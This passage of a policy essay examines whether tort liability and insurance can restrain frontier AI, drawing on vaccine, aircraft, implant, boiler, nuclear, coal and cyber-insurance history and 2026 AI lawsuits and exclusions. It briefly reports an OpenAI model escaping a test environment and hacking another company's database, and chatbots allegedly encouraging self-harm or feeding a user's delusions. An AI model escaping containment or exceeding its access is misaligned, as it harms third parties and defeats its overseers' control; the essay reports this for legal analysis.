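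Galasso and Luo expect the implant makers' problem to recur where large companies supply many small innovators, harms are hard to predict, and the innovators could go bankrupt. They name AI and robotics as possible examples.

### How the cases do on the four tests

| Test | DTP vaccine | Small aircraft | Implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured value | Manufacturers kept little of a large benefit | Probably higher, since buyers paid for most of the benefit | Almost none for suppliers, about a tenth for device makers |
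| Cause | Lawsuits probably drove out two manufacturers, though high fixed costs may have helped | Liability was one of several causes | Strong evidence that suppliers left because of lawsuits |
| Substitute | None that protected children equally well | Used aircraft and kits | Few other materials, and finding them was expensive |
| Duration and leakage | A few years, with production never stopping completely | Cessna stopped piston production for ten years | About a decade, with foreign firms less affected |

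The implant case is the best counterexample to the claim that no realistic cost can outweigh a builder's gain. It has a clear cause, a good comparison group and no easy substitute. It is weak on the captured value test, because the suppliers who refused to sell gave up so little. Their share of the value in the builder's formula was close to zero, so even a small expected loss outweighed it. A supplier that earned billions from implants would have had good reason to stay and fight the lawsuits.

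Small aircraft show that liability can also hurt an industry whose customers pay for most of what they get. But the industry declined for so many reasons that this case can't show whether liability alone would have been enough to cause the decline.

### Why Congress stepped in

Defenders of the inevitability argument could say that these cases support it, because Congress changed the law when lawsuits threatened something valuable. Congress did this for all three industries, even though most American liability law comes from the states.

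But Congress was slow to rescue these industries. It acted two years after the vaccine shortage, eight years after Cessna stopped making piston aircraft, and eight years after Vitek went bankrupt. Implant research lost during the delay was never recovered. The laws also left some liability in place. A vaccine manufacturer is still liable for a contaminated batch, an aircraft manufacturer for a defect in a ten-year-old aircraft, and an implant maker for a bad design.

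Congress was also responding to people who stood to lose the products. Parents could not get booster shots for their children, and executives of device companies told senators that patients might lose access to implants that kept them alive. This suggests that a product's benefits to other people can help a company politically, even though they do nothing to keep it in business. Lawsuits can easily stop a product with large benefits and small profits, but a legislature may also be most willing to save that kind of product.

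These three industries are well known partly because Congress rescued them, so they may make such rescues seem more common than they are. Lawsuits also drove Johns-Manville, the largest American asbestos manufacturer, into bankruptcy in 1982, and Congress never passed a law to save the asbestos industry. Asbestos had killed many of the people who worked with it, and builders could use other kinds of insulation.

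## Liability for harm caused by frontier AI

Tort law, under which people sue over injuries, already requires AI developers in the United States to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property, although no legislature wrote this duty with AI in mind. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey (2024) concluded that a developer who neglects safety runs a considerable legal risk, but that the result of a suit is hard to predict. Each state has its own tort law, and juries apply broad standards to unfamiliar facts. Similar uncertainty about liability led DuPont to stop supplying makers of medical implants, but the leading AI developers have far more to lose by leaving their market.

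### What an injured person must prove

In a negligence suit, the injured person must show that the developer took too little care and that this caused an injury of a kind the law compensates. In a product liability suit, they must show that the model was a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. Courts usually call a design defective if it is less safe than consumers would expect, or if a safer design would have been worth its cost.

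Juries judge whether a developer was careful partly by what the rest of the industry does. If most developers test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, one that skips the tests will look careless. A developer that adopts a good precaution can therefore raise the legal standard for its rivals. Outsiders who sue may still struggle to find an expert who can explain to a jury what went wrong. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), many independent testers used to work for the leading developers and need those companies' permission to examine their models.

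Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida held that a chatbot is one, in a mother's suit against the start-up Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. A Missouri appeals court treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product the same year. A California state court ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but it let negligence claims against them continue. California matters most here because plaintiffs have filed many of the suits against OpenAI there.

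Even where a model counts as a product, product liability covers only harm from selling or distributing it. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked into another company's database. OpenAI had not sold that model, so a victim would have to prove negligence. The same is true if a thief steals a model from a developer and misuses it. The Florida Supreme Court may have helped such victims in 2008, when it held that those who keep anthrax must take care to stop criminals from stealing it.

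Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. In the Character.AI and OpenAI cases, the person who died may have had other troubles, and OpenAI has argued this in its defence. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours stricter rules, adds that even a plaintiff who proves the developer should have tested its model more must also prove that more testing would have prevented the injury, and nobody can trace that through the model's billions of parameters. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless and the accident is the kind that care would have made less likely.

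Liability is harder to assign when nobody knows which model was used to cause the harm. A developer can log what users do with a model it runs on its own computers, but not with one that people download and run themselves. A developer that offers its model for download may therefore be harder to sue after a cyberattack, even though that method of release is riskier.

If someone else misuses a model, most American courts hold the developer liable only if it was careless and could reasonably have foreseen the misuse. Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey expect states to differ on this, as they do on liability for guns. Developers' own warnings about terrorism and hacking would make it harder for them to argue that they could not have foreseen such misuse.

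Contracts stop some claims before they reach a jury. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes how software companies use them to disclaim liability, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, note that a contract can sometimes limit a developer's duty of care. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a hospital that buys access to a model may have waived its own claims, but not those of a stranger whose records the model leaks.

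Negligence law also gives little protection to people who lose only money. If a carelessly built AI sales model tricks a customer out of $5,000, the customer usually has no negligence claim against the developer. Ramakrishnan wants judges to fill this gap by requiring developers to guard against model behaviour that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it.

### What the lawsuits have changed

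Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle the Florida case and four others. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025, while families were suing it, that users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This restricted deployment and gave up part of the company's market, though the suits were probably not the only reason, since regulators and legislators were also pressing the company.

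OpenAI's response has been milder. On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, sued the company. The same day, OpenAI published a post about how it hoped to improve its safeguards, such as by making it easier for users to reach emergency services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

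The Raines also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week to launch its GPT-4o model a day before a Google release. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. If a jury believed the family, the verdict would give every developer a reason not to cut testing short, which could delay some releases by weeks or months.

Early in 2026 a San Francisco judge arranged for similar suits against OpenAI to proceed together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts 12 suits, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. In April a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to pause a separate case about a murder-suicide. He reasoned that OpenAI may have known different things about the danger to users and the danger to other people, as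 Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports. Both rulings are procedural, and neither decides whether ChatGPT caused a death.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more suits on October 16. In another suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for her to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

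A court can also restrict deployment directly. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account locked for several weeks after his former girlfriend said the chatbot had fed his delusions about her. None of these suits has stopped OpenAI from training new models.

The largest payment so far was for pirated books, not injuries. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. A judge had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which needs no permission. Anthropic therefore paid for how it got the books and remained free to go on training models. The settlement changed developers' costs and gave them a reason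 to buy their books.

The settlement was slightly more than Anthropic's revenue for that quarter, but a year later the company was taking in the same amount about every eight days. The cost could have been far higher, because copyright law lets a court award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, even if the owner cannot prove any loss. For 500,000 books, that comes to up to $75 billion, which Anthropic could not have paid out of its revenue. A fixed sum for each violation can evidently threaten even a frontier developer, because it avoids the arguments about causation and loss that weaken injury claims.

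### New rules in Europe and Congress

European Union countries have until December 9, 2026, to write the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, while American courts are divided on that question. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. Developers cannot use contracts to avoid liability to victims. But the directive doesn't cover purely economic loss, or free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

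The directive applies only to products that reach the market after the deadline, so it has not yet changed developers' liability. It will probably raise the cost of deployment in Europe, and might persuade a developer to delay launching there. It does not allow anyone to claim compensation from a developer merely for training a model.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove negligence claims over AI, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) treats the two proposals as signs of a shift towards stricter liability, though the withdrawal suggests that the shift has limits.

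The SAFE AI Act, proposed in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Depending on its final wording, this could help victims of an escape like the one in July, who must now prove that the developer was careless. But the act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A separate bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee would define AI systems as products. Neither bill has become law, so they have not yet changed development, deployment or costs.

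### When the harm is larger than the developer

A company cannot pay more than it has. In the example used earlier, with all sums in billions of dollars, the builder stood to gain 40 if it paid for no harm. Under full liability (λ = 1), it gave up the project because a 1% chance of 10,000 of harm meant an expected payment of 100. But if its assets are only 1,000, it expects to pay 1% of 1,000, or 10, so it still expects to gain 30 and goes ahead.

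In the formula, the expected payment changes from λpH to p × min(λH, A), where A is the builder's assets. The builder would need assets of at least 4,000 for liability to cancel its gain of 40. For a company with Anthropic's market value of about 1,500, the expected payment would be 15. This figure is an overestimate, because a company that caused a disaster would immediately lose much of its market value.

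A judgment-proof builder also has less reason to be careful. Spending another 10 to halve the chance of disaster would reduce its expected payment only from 10 to 5, so it would rather keep the money.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between three safety regimes. The last two columns show the cost of each regime plus the expected harm, and that cost plus the developer's own expected payment.

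| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one. A negligence rule can lead to a better result because it rewards care. If courts would excuse a developer that had adopted the advanced regime, the developer would pay only the $50 million for that regime, which is less than the $60 million it would pay with the basic one.

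Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but the incentive is too weak on his own figures. Even if that regime guaranteed victory in court, it would cost $200 million, so the developer would do better to choose the basic regime and risk bankruptcy.

Large liability claims can make a developer more reckless. A company that expects a lawsuit to bankrupt it in two years has little left to lose, so it may rush out a risky model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

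### Proposed remedies

Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* calls for strict liability and wider use of punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If a model did limited harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the risk it took as well as the harm. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI likewise argues that developers should face consequences for limited harms that show a catastrophe was reasonably likely.

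In the running example, the builder has assets of 1,000, so it would not pay for 9,000 of the harm. That unpaid harm has an expected value of 90. If the chance of a near miss were 20%, a punitive award of 450 for a near miss would add 90 to the builder's expected costs, and the builder would again face the whole expected harm of about 100. But if the chance were only 2%, even an award of 1,000, all of its assets, would add just 20. The builder would still expect to gain 10, so it would build.

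Near-miss damages depend on small accidents being much more common than disasters. That seems plausible for a model that often helps amateurs with dangerous chemistry, but less so for one that behaves well until it can do enormous damage.

American courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They normally award them only for malice or reckless indifference, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Under that limit, a builder whose near miss did 1 unit of harm could pay about 10 units in total, far short of 450.

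The proposal also gives developers another reason to hide their near misses. Ramakrishnan considers this a general fault of liability, since a company that investigates its own risks creates evidence for the people suing it. He suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harms or disclose them, and personal liability for directors in some catastrophes if they did not hire independent investigators. Directors could not pay for a catastrophe either, but the threat of losing their own fortunes might influence them more than the threat of the company's bankruptcy.

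Weil's other remedy is strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, activities that already carry strict liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a state law that would apply this rule to catastrophic harm from frontier models. The draft would also void liability waivers and contracts that make others pay on the developer's behalf.

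Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with dangers that no known precaution would prevent. Ramakrishnan answers that a court can treat releasing the model as careless in itself, and he found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He seems right about the law, at least for models that behave outrageously. Strict liability would still save victims the trouble and expense of proving carelessness. But it would not help them collect damages from a developer that cannot pay, and it could stop projects that mostly benefit people other than the developer.

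Other remedies draw on money from outside the company, such as an insurer's. If the law required the builder in the example to buy insurance for 3,000 of harm beyond its own assets, a fair premium would be 30. The premium and the 10 the builder already expected to pay would together cancel its gain, if an insurer was willing to sell the policy.

A legislature could instead spread liability across the industry. Suppose each of five identical builders had to pay up to 1,000 whenever any of them caused a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster would be 4.9%, so each would expect to pay 49 and lose 9 overall. If a builder could escape liability by leaving the industry, one would leave and the other four would roughly break even. If builders remained liable after leaving, each one's own project would add only about 10 to its expected payments, so all five would keep building. Either way,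 each builder would have a strong interest in its rivals' safety.

International cases are harder still. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised the question of which country's courts and laws should apply. If a company in South-East Asia built a medical chatbot on an American model, a patient might have a clear claim against the local company but a very doubtful one against the American developer. Tran considers pooled international funds like those for nuclear accidents, but doubts that countries competing in AI would agree to pay into them.

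### Which harms liability can restrain

Liability is most likely to restrain harms when the victims are identifiable, the developer can reduce the harm, and the developer has enough assets to cover the damages. Injuries from chatbots that encourage self-harm or give bad medical advice fit this description. Developers would usually respond by making the product safer or restricting who can use it. The injury suits so far are much too small to stop a frontier model altogether.

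The threat of bankruptcy still gives companies some reason to avoid catastrophes. In a discussion of Weil's proposal, one reader argued that the risk of losing the whole company should deter even a giant such as Meta, while another worried that tort law would discourage only smaller incidents. Both could be right, since a bankrupted company loses the same amount whether it does $2 trillion or $20 trillion of harm. After the worst outcomes, such as a collapse of government or human extinction, there would be no court to award damages and perhaps nobody to claim them. Only near-miss damages, or some other charge due before the harm occurs, could help deter those outcomes.

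In an economic model by Chen and colleagues, making companies liable for more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy. But when research could reduce extreme risks, liability cannot produce the best result in the model, and rules that limit those risks directly can do better.

### Whether legislatures would rescue AI

Congress protected vaccine makers from liability after lawsuits had left the country with too few of them. AI has had no similar shortage. Customers have plenty of models to choose from, and developers spend far less on legal bills than on compute, so legislators have had little reason to give them the same protection.

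Republican senator Cynthia Lummis introduced a bill in 2025 that would shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). SB 813, a California bill, proposed a shield for developers that met standards set by third parties, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*.

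Other lawmakers have moved in the opposite direction. California has barred defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence, and another of its laws lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots.

If lawsuits threatened the supply of AI, legislatures would probably step in to protect developers, because businesses and many chatbot users would ask them to. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) compares ordinary liability with two alternatives that a legislature might choose: immunity for developers that adopt safeguards, and a no-fault fund like the one for vaccine injuries. A fund would protect developers' profits but reduce their incentive to prevent harm, unless riskier developers had to pay more into it. Conditional immunity would keep some of that incentive, because developers that dropped the safeguards would lose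 their protection.

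## Insurance, from nuclear power to AI exclusions

Insurers can restrain a technology by refusing to cover it, which stops a firm whose customers, lenders or government insist on insurance. They can also cover only firms that work safely, which redirects the technology instead of stopping it. Insurers helped make steam boilers safer by inspecting them. Refusing cover has been less effective, because Congress took over much of the risk of nuclear power, and when some insurers refused to cover coal, others continued.

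American insurers are starting to refuse to cover harm caused by AI. Whether this slows frontier AI depends largely on whether its developers need insurance.

### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make a technology more dangerous. A firm that has passed the cost of accidents to an insurer has less reason to prevent them, a problem economists call moral hazard.

Suppose a factory's boiler has a 1% chance of exploding each year. An explosion would do $1 million of damage to the neighbours, and the owner would be liable for all of it. Maintenance costs $2,000 a year and halves the chance of an explosion. The table shows the owner's expected yearly costs if the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out.

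| Owner's situation | Without maintenance | With maintenance | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, enough money to pay | $10,000 | $7,000 | Maintains the boiler |
| Full cover at a fixed price | $10,000 | $12,000 | Neglects it |
| Full cover, with a lower price for passing a $500 inspection | $10,000 | $7,500 | Maintains it |
| No insurance, only $100,000 of assets | $1,000 | $2,500 | Neglects it |

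The insurer can also reduce moral hazard by making the owner bear part of the loss. If the owner had to pay the first $500,000 of any damage, maintenance would save the owner $2,500 a year in expected payments, more than it costs.

An owner who could pay for the damage would maintain the boiler even without insurance, so an inspector could only restore the care that insurance had removed. But the owner with $100,000 would neglect the boiler, and a law requiring this owner to buy the policy with the inspection would get it maintained. Insurance can therefore make an industry safer only if something other than insurance was already making firms careless.

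### Steam boilers

In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and more than 1,100 people died. The next year a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. They took the idea from Manchester, England, where in the 1850s factory owners had set up an association to inspect boilers.

Hartford's inspectors examined each boiler before the company insured it and regularly afterwards, looking for corrosion, cracked plates and jammed safety valves. An owner who ignored the inspectors could lose cover. Inspections were expensive, but they saved Hartford from paying claims by preventing explosions. The company also drew up specifications for new boilers, which gave manufacturers a reason to build boilers that Hartford would insure.

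Private inspection was not enough, and boilers were still exploding often in the early 1900s. Insurers had no say over owners who bought no policy. After an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people in 1905, Massachusetts wrote boiler rules. About a decade after the accident, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code with help from Hartford's engineers, and states made it law.

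Steam power kept growing throughout this period, so the insurers steered it towards safer designs without noticeably slowing it. It helped that inspectors could see most of the dangers, explosions were common enough for engineers to learn what caused them, and no single explosion could bankrupt the insurer.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, insurers had no record of reactor accidents to learn from, and one accident could cost more than any of them could pay. American insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover for each reactor. In March 1957, a government study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage.

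Manufacturers and electricity companies told Congress that they would not go ahead with such a gap in their insurance. Reactors were a small part of the business of General Electric and Westinghouse, and an accident could have ruined the rest of each company. DuPont later made a similar choice about implant makers.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. The Act required the operator of a large reactor to buy all the private insurance available, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability to victims at the sum of the two. The cost of a $7 billion accident would have been divided as follows.

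| Who would bear the cost | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | $60 million | 0.9% |
| Federal government | $500 million | 7.1% |
| Victims, unless Congress voted them more | $6,440 million | 92% |

In the builder's formula, λ is the share of the harm charged to the builder. The Act brought it close to zero. The operator paid its insurance premiums and a small government fee. The possible harm was as large as before, but almost none of it counted in the decision to build.

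The insurers' refusal had probably held back private reactors for about three years. Congress overrode it because it wanted nuclear power, and utilities ordered reactors rapidly in the 1960s. This case supports the inevitability argument only for technologies that a government wants enough to carry the risk itself.

Congress later moved most of the risk back to the industry. Under amendments passed in 1975, every reactor operator must contribute if an accident anywhere in the country costs more than the plant's private insurance covers. Each site now has $500 million in private insurance, and the contributions would bring total coverage to about $16 billion. Operators therefore have a financial interest in one another's safety.

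They also own a mutual insurer, which covers damage to their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident, the industry set up an institute whose inspectors rate every American nuclear plant, and the mutual has used those ratings in setting premiums. Nuclear insurers thus did some of what Hartford had done for boilers, but only after the government had made the business possible.

### Coal

Insurers withdrew from coal because of climate change and pressure from campaigners, even though they had covered mines and power stations for generations and knew how to price the risk. Large European firms such as AXA, Allianz and Swiss Re began to restrict cover for coal from 2017. Chubb, a large insurer with most of its business in the United States, followed in 2019. Coal brought in a small part of their premiums, so they lost little income by leaving.

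An insurer's refusal can still hurt a coal company because banks rarely lend money for an uninsured power station. As insurers leave, those that remain can charge more. Swiss Re's withdrawal had a wider effect because Swiss Re is a reinsurer. It insures other insurers, which may take on less risk without its support.

It is hard to tell how much this raised the cost of coal, because premiums are private and insurance prices were also rising in other industries around 2020. But the effect on a working mine is probably small. If a mine spends $2 of every $100 on insurance and its premium doubles, its costs rise by 2%. By comparison, the price of Australian export coal rose from about $50 a tonne in 2020 to more than $400 in 2022. A mine earning such prices would pay a much larger premium if any insurer would sell it a policy.

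New projects are more vulnerable, because their owners have to borrow before they have any coal to sell. Dozens of insurers said they would not cover the Carmichael mine in Queensland. Its Indian owner, Adani, had already shrunk the project in 2018 and funded it itself after banks refused to lend. The mine still began exporting around the end of 2021. Banks and insurers seem to have shrunk and delayed it, though weak coal prices and years of lawsuits also contributed.

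World coal use reached a record in 2024. China burns more than half of the total, and few Chinese insurers have stopped insuring coal. A coal company can still get insurance as long as enough insurers are willing to cover it. In 1957, by contrast, all the American insurers together could not cover a reactor accident.

### When insurance makes an industry safer

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout derives a general test from a large collection of such cases. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business that could gain if governments required developers to buy cover. He states that the company did not fund the research.

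The first step of his test is to look for anything that makes firms take too little care before they buy insurance, since insurers can do good only by correcting it. The second is to ask whether insurers will do enough to outweigh the moral hazard they create. They can inspect customers, charge careless ones more, make customers bear part of each loss, refuse claims after gross negligence, pay for safety research or even lobby for stricter laws.

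Trout expects insurers to add little when accidents mainly hurt a firm's own customers, because the firm already loses sales over them. For example, customers hesitate to use an AI model for important work if it states falsehoods as facts, so every developer has a commercial reason to fix the problem. Developers have less commercial reason to prevent catastrophes that would mostly hurt strangers, because such events are rare and uncertain, and preventing one does not reliably win customers.

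He finds several reasons why frontier developers may neglect catastrophes. Safety research costs money immediately, while much of the benefit goes to rivals who can read the results. Developers are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. A disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all of them, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power, but each company bears only part of that loss. Young industries also attract overconfident founders.

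As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports that developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey measures what researchers think, so it is weaker evidence than the rushed tests. Neither establishes how much care would be enough.

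### Whether developers could pay

Trout had expected the judgment-proof problem to matter most, as Weil thinks it does, and writes that his conclusion surprised him. He asked whether each developer could pay $20 billion, which he takes to be the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several.

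Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly pay. Using mid-2025 figures, Trout thought that many start-ups could not, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. By October 2026, however, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, more than six times the sum in Trout's test, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It raised another $81.3 billion in its November share sale.

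This strengthens Trout's conclusion that $20 billion of insurance would do little to make the leading developers solvent, but they still couldn't pay for every disaster. Trout chose $20 billion as an amount insurers could cover, not as a limit on the harm AI could do. If a disaster cost $10 trillion, every developer would be judgment-proof, and an extra $20 billion would cover 0.2% of the loss.

Trout also doubts that money is what mainly motivates these companies' leaders. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of an accident. This is only an intuition, but if it is right, it also weakens the case for liability, which relies on the same financial incentives.

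### A compulsory insurer for catastrophes

Trout does not expect a suitable insurance market to form on its own. He proposes a law requiring a few major developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, while leaving routine accidents to the existing market. He would encourage them to use one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual. He would also forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the only company they cover, since a developer using one would be paying premiums to itself.

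A single insurer would have no competitors, so it would have less reason to ignore bad practice to win business. It could pay for safety research that no developer would fund alone, because all its customers would benefit. If it were a mutual, each member would help pay for the others' disasters and so would want them to be careful.

But the members would own the insurer that was supposed to discipline them, and if they all wanted to move fast, they could choose lax rules. The nuclear comparison is less reassuring here because when American utilities began inspecting one another, most had a monopoly in their own area and lost nothing by sharing what they knew. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so they might refuse to let an insurer partly owned by their rivals see how they train their models.

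The premium itself would probably not stop anyone from developing AI. In a rough calculation of the size of the American market, Trout assumes that cover costs 2% to 3% of the sum insured. At that rate, $20 billion of cover would cost $400 million to $600 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of about $68 billion. An insurer might charge much more for a new and poorly understood risk, but even a 10% rate would cost only about 3% of that revenue.

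If the law required developers to have insurance before training a frontier model, insurers could influence development through the conditions they set. An insurer could stop the training by refusing a policy, however much the model would earn, or redirect development by covering everything except one dangerous experiment. Both would depend on the government enforcing the requirement.

No insurer could cover human extinction. In other work, Trout has suggested that the government could charge developers for risks that the market cannot insure and spend the money on safety. The charge would work like a tax, and because developers would pay it in advance, it could help deter even disasters that liability cannot.

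The price would be hard to set. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Someone who thinks the true figure is one in a million would set a charge at least 100,000 times smaller. Officials would have no accident records to settle the argument.

### The record of cyber insurance

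The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are much more doubtful. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they draw lessons for AI from cyber insurance, which covers companies' losses from hacking. Many people had hoped that cyber insurers would improve computer security as Hartford had improved boiler safety, but the results have been disappointing.

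Cyber insurers often assessed new customers by questionnaire, which a company could complete without being secure. Attackers changed their methods, so last year's claims were a poor guide to next year's. Insurers that demanded expensive precautions risked losing business to competitors that asked for less. After an attack, insurers often sent in lawyers first, who sometimes discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong, in case someone suing the company obtained the report. That may have reduced the company's legal costs, but it kept other companies from learning how to prevent the next attack.

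Trout acknowledges that critics have found similar faults in other kinds of insurance. Insurers have underpriced risks to gain market share, failed to work together and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information.

Cyber insurers became stricter after ransomware attacks caused heavy losses around 2020. They raised their prices, and many began to refuse companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. This shows that insurers can learn, but they learned by paying many claims, and nobody would want to learn how to prevent AI catastrophes that way.

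| What helps an insurer reduce harm | Steam boilers | Cyberattacks | Catastrophes from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can see whether a customer is careful | Yes, by inspecting the boiler | Only partly | Only with deep access to the developer |
| Past losses are a good guide | Yes, for most causes | For a short time | No, because there are almost none |
| One failure affects few customers | Yes | No, since many use the same software | No, since many use the same model |

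Frontier AI looks more like cyber risk than like boilers, and insurers have even less data on past losses for it than for either. Schwarcz and Wolff's warning is therefore persuasive for an ordinary market in which many insurers compete to sell AI policies. It is less persuasive against Trout's scheme, in which an insurer would face no price competition and could examine each of its few customers in detail. Some of this scrutiny may already be possible, since Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators embedded in the company. But no country has set up an insurer like the one Trout describes, so there is no direct evidence of how well his scheme would work.

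### The exclusions of 2026

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. Brokers told the industry in 2025 to expect claims under existing policies for common AI failures, such as a model inventing facts or infringing copyright. Courts usually read an unclear policy in the customer's favour, according to Trout. Insurers lost money this way in the 2010s, when customers claimed for cyberattacks under policies that did not mention cyberattacks.

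Even then, insurance offered only limited cover for catastrophes. Trout writes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a company with a limit of $5 million for each claim leaks 100,000 people's data and 50 of them sue, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all 50 lawsuits.

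Insurers now exclude AI by name. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, has written three AI exclusions that an insurer can add to a business's general liability policy. The first came into use in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes what each one removes from coverage.

| Verisk form | Harm from generative AI that it excludes |
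|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Injury to people, damage to property, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some invasions of privacy |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Injury to people and damage to property, under the separate cover for a firm's products and finished work |

The insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion, which removes cover for almost any use or development of AI, and even for failing to notice that someone else's material came from an AI. Berkley wrote it for three kinds of policy, including directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when people sue the individuals who run a company.

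State regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from general liability policies, according to a report in The Information cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the insurers that made these requests. The PYMNTS article also cites a law firm's estimate that Verisk's wording underlies about 82% of American property and casualty policies.

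Regulators allowed insurers to use the exclusions, but each insurer can still decide whether to add them to a policy, so these figures do not mean that 80% of businesses have lost their AI cover. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, did not know how many insurers were adding them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expected rapid adoption but told Insurance Journal that some insurers might hold back because customers would object, or might cover AI for a higher premium.

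The rise in lawsuits gives insurers a reason to act. AI-related suits in the United States rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to the insurance broker Gallagher. The trade publication Carrier Management reports that the count came from Testudo, an AI underwriter. Testudo has an interest in businesses taking the risk seriously. Patent and copyright claims each made up a little over a tenth of the cases.

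Other companies have started selling the cover that traditional insurers are removing. Munich Re and start-ups such as Armilla, Corgi and Embroker offer separate AI liability policies with limits of $2 million to $50 million. Premiums run from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. The cyber insurance market began the same way, after insurers excluded hacking from their ordinary policies.

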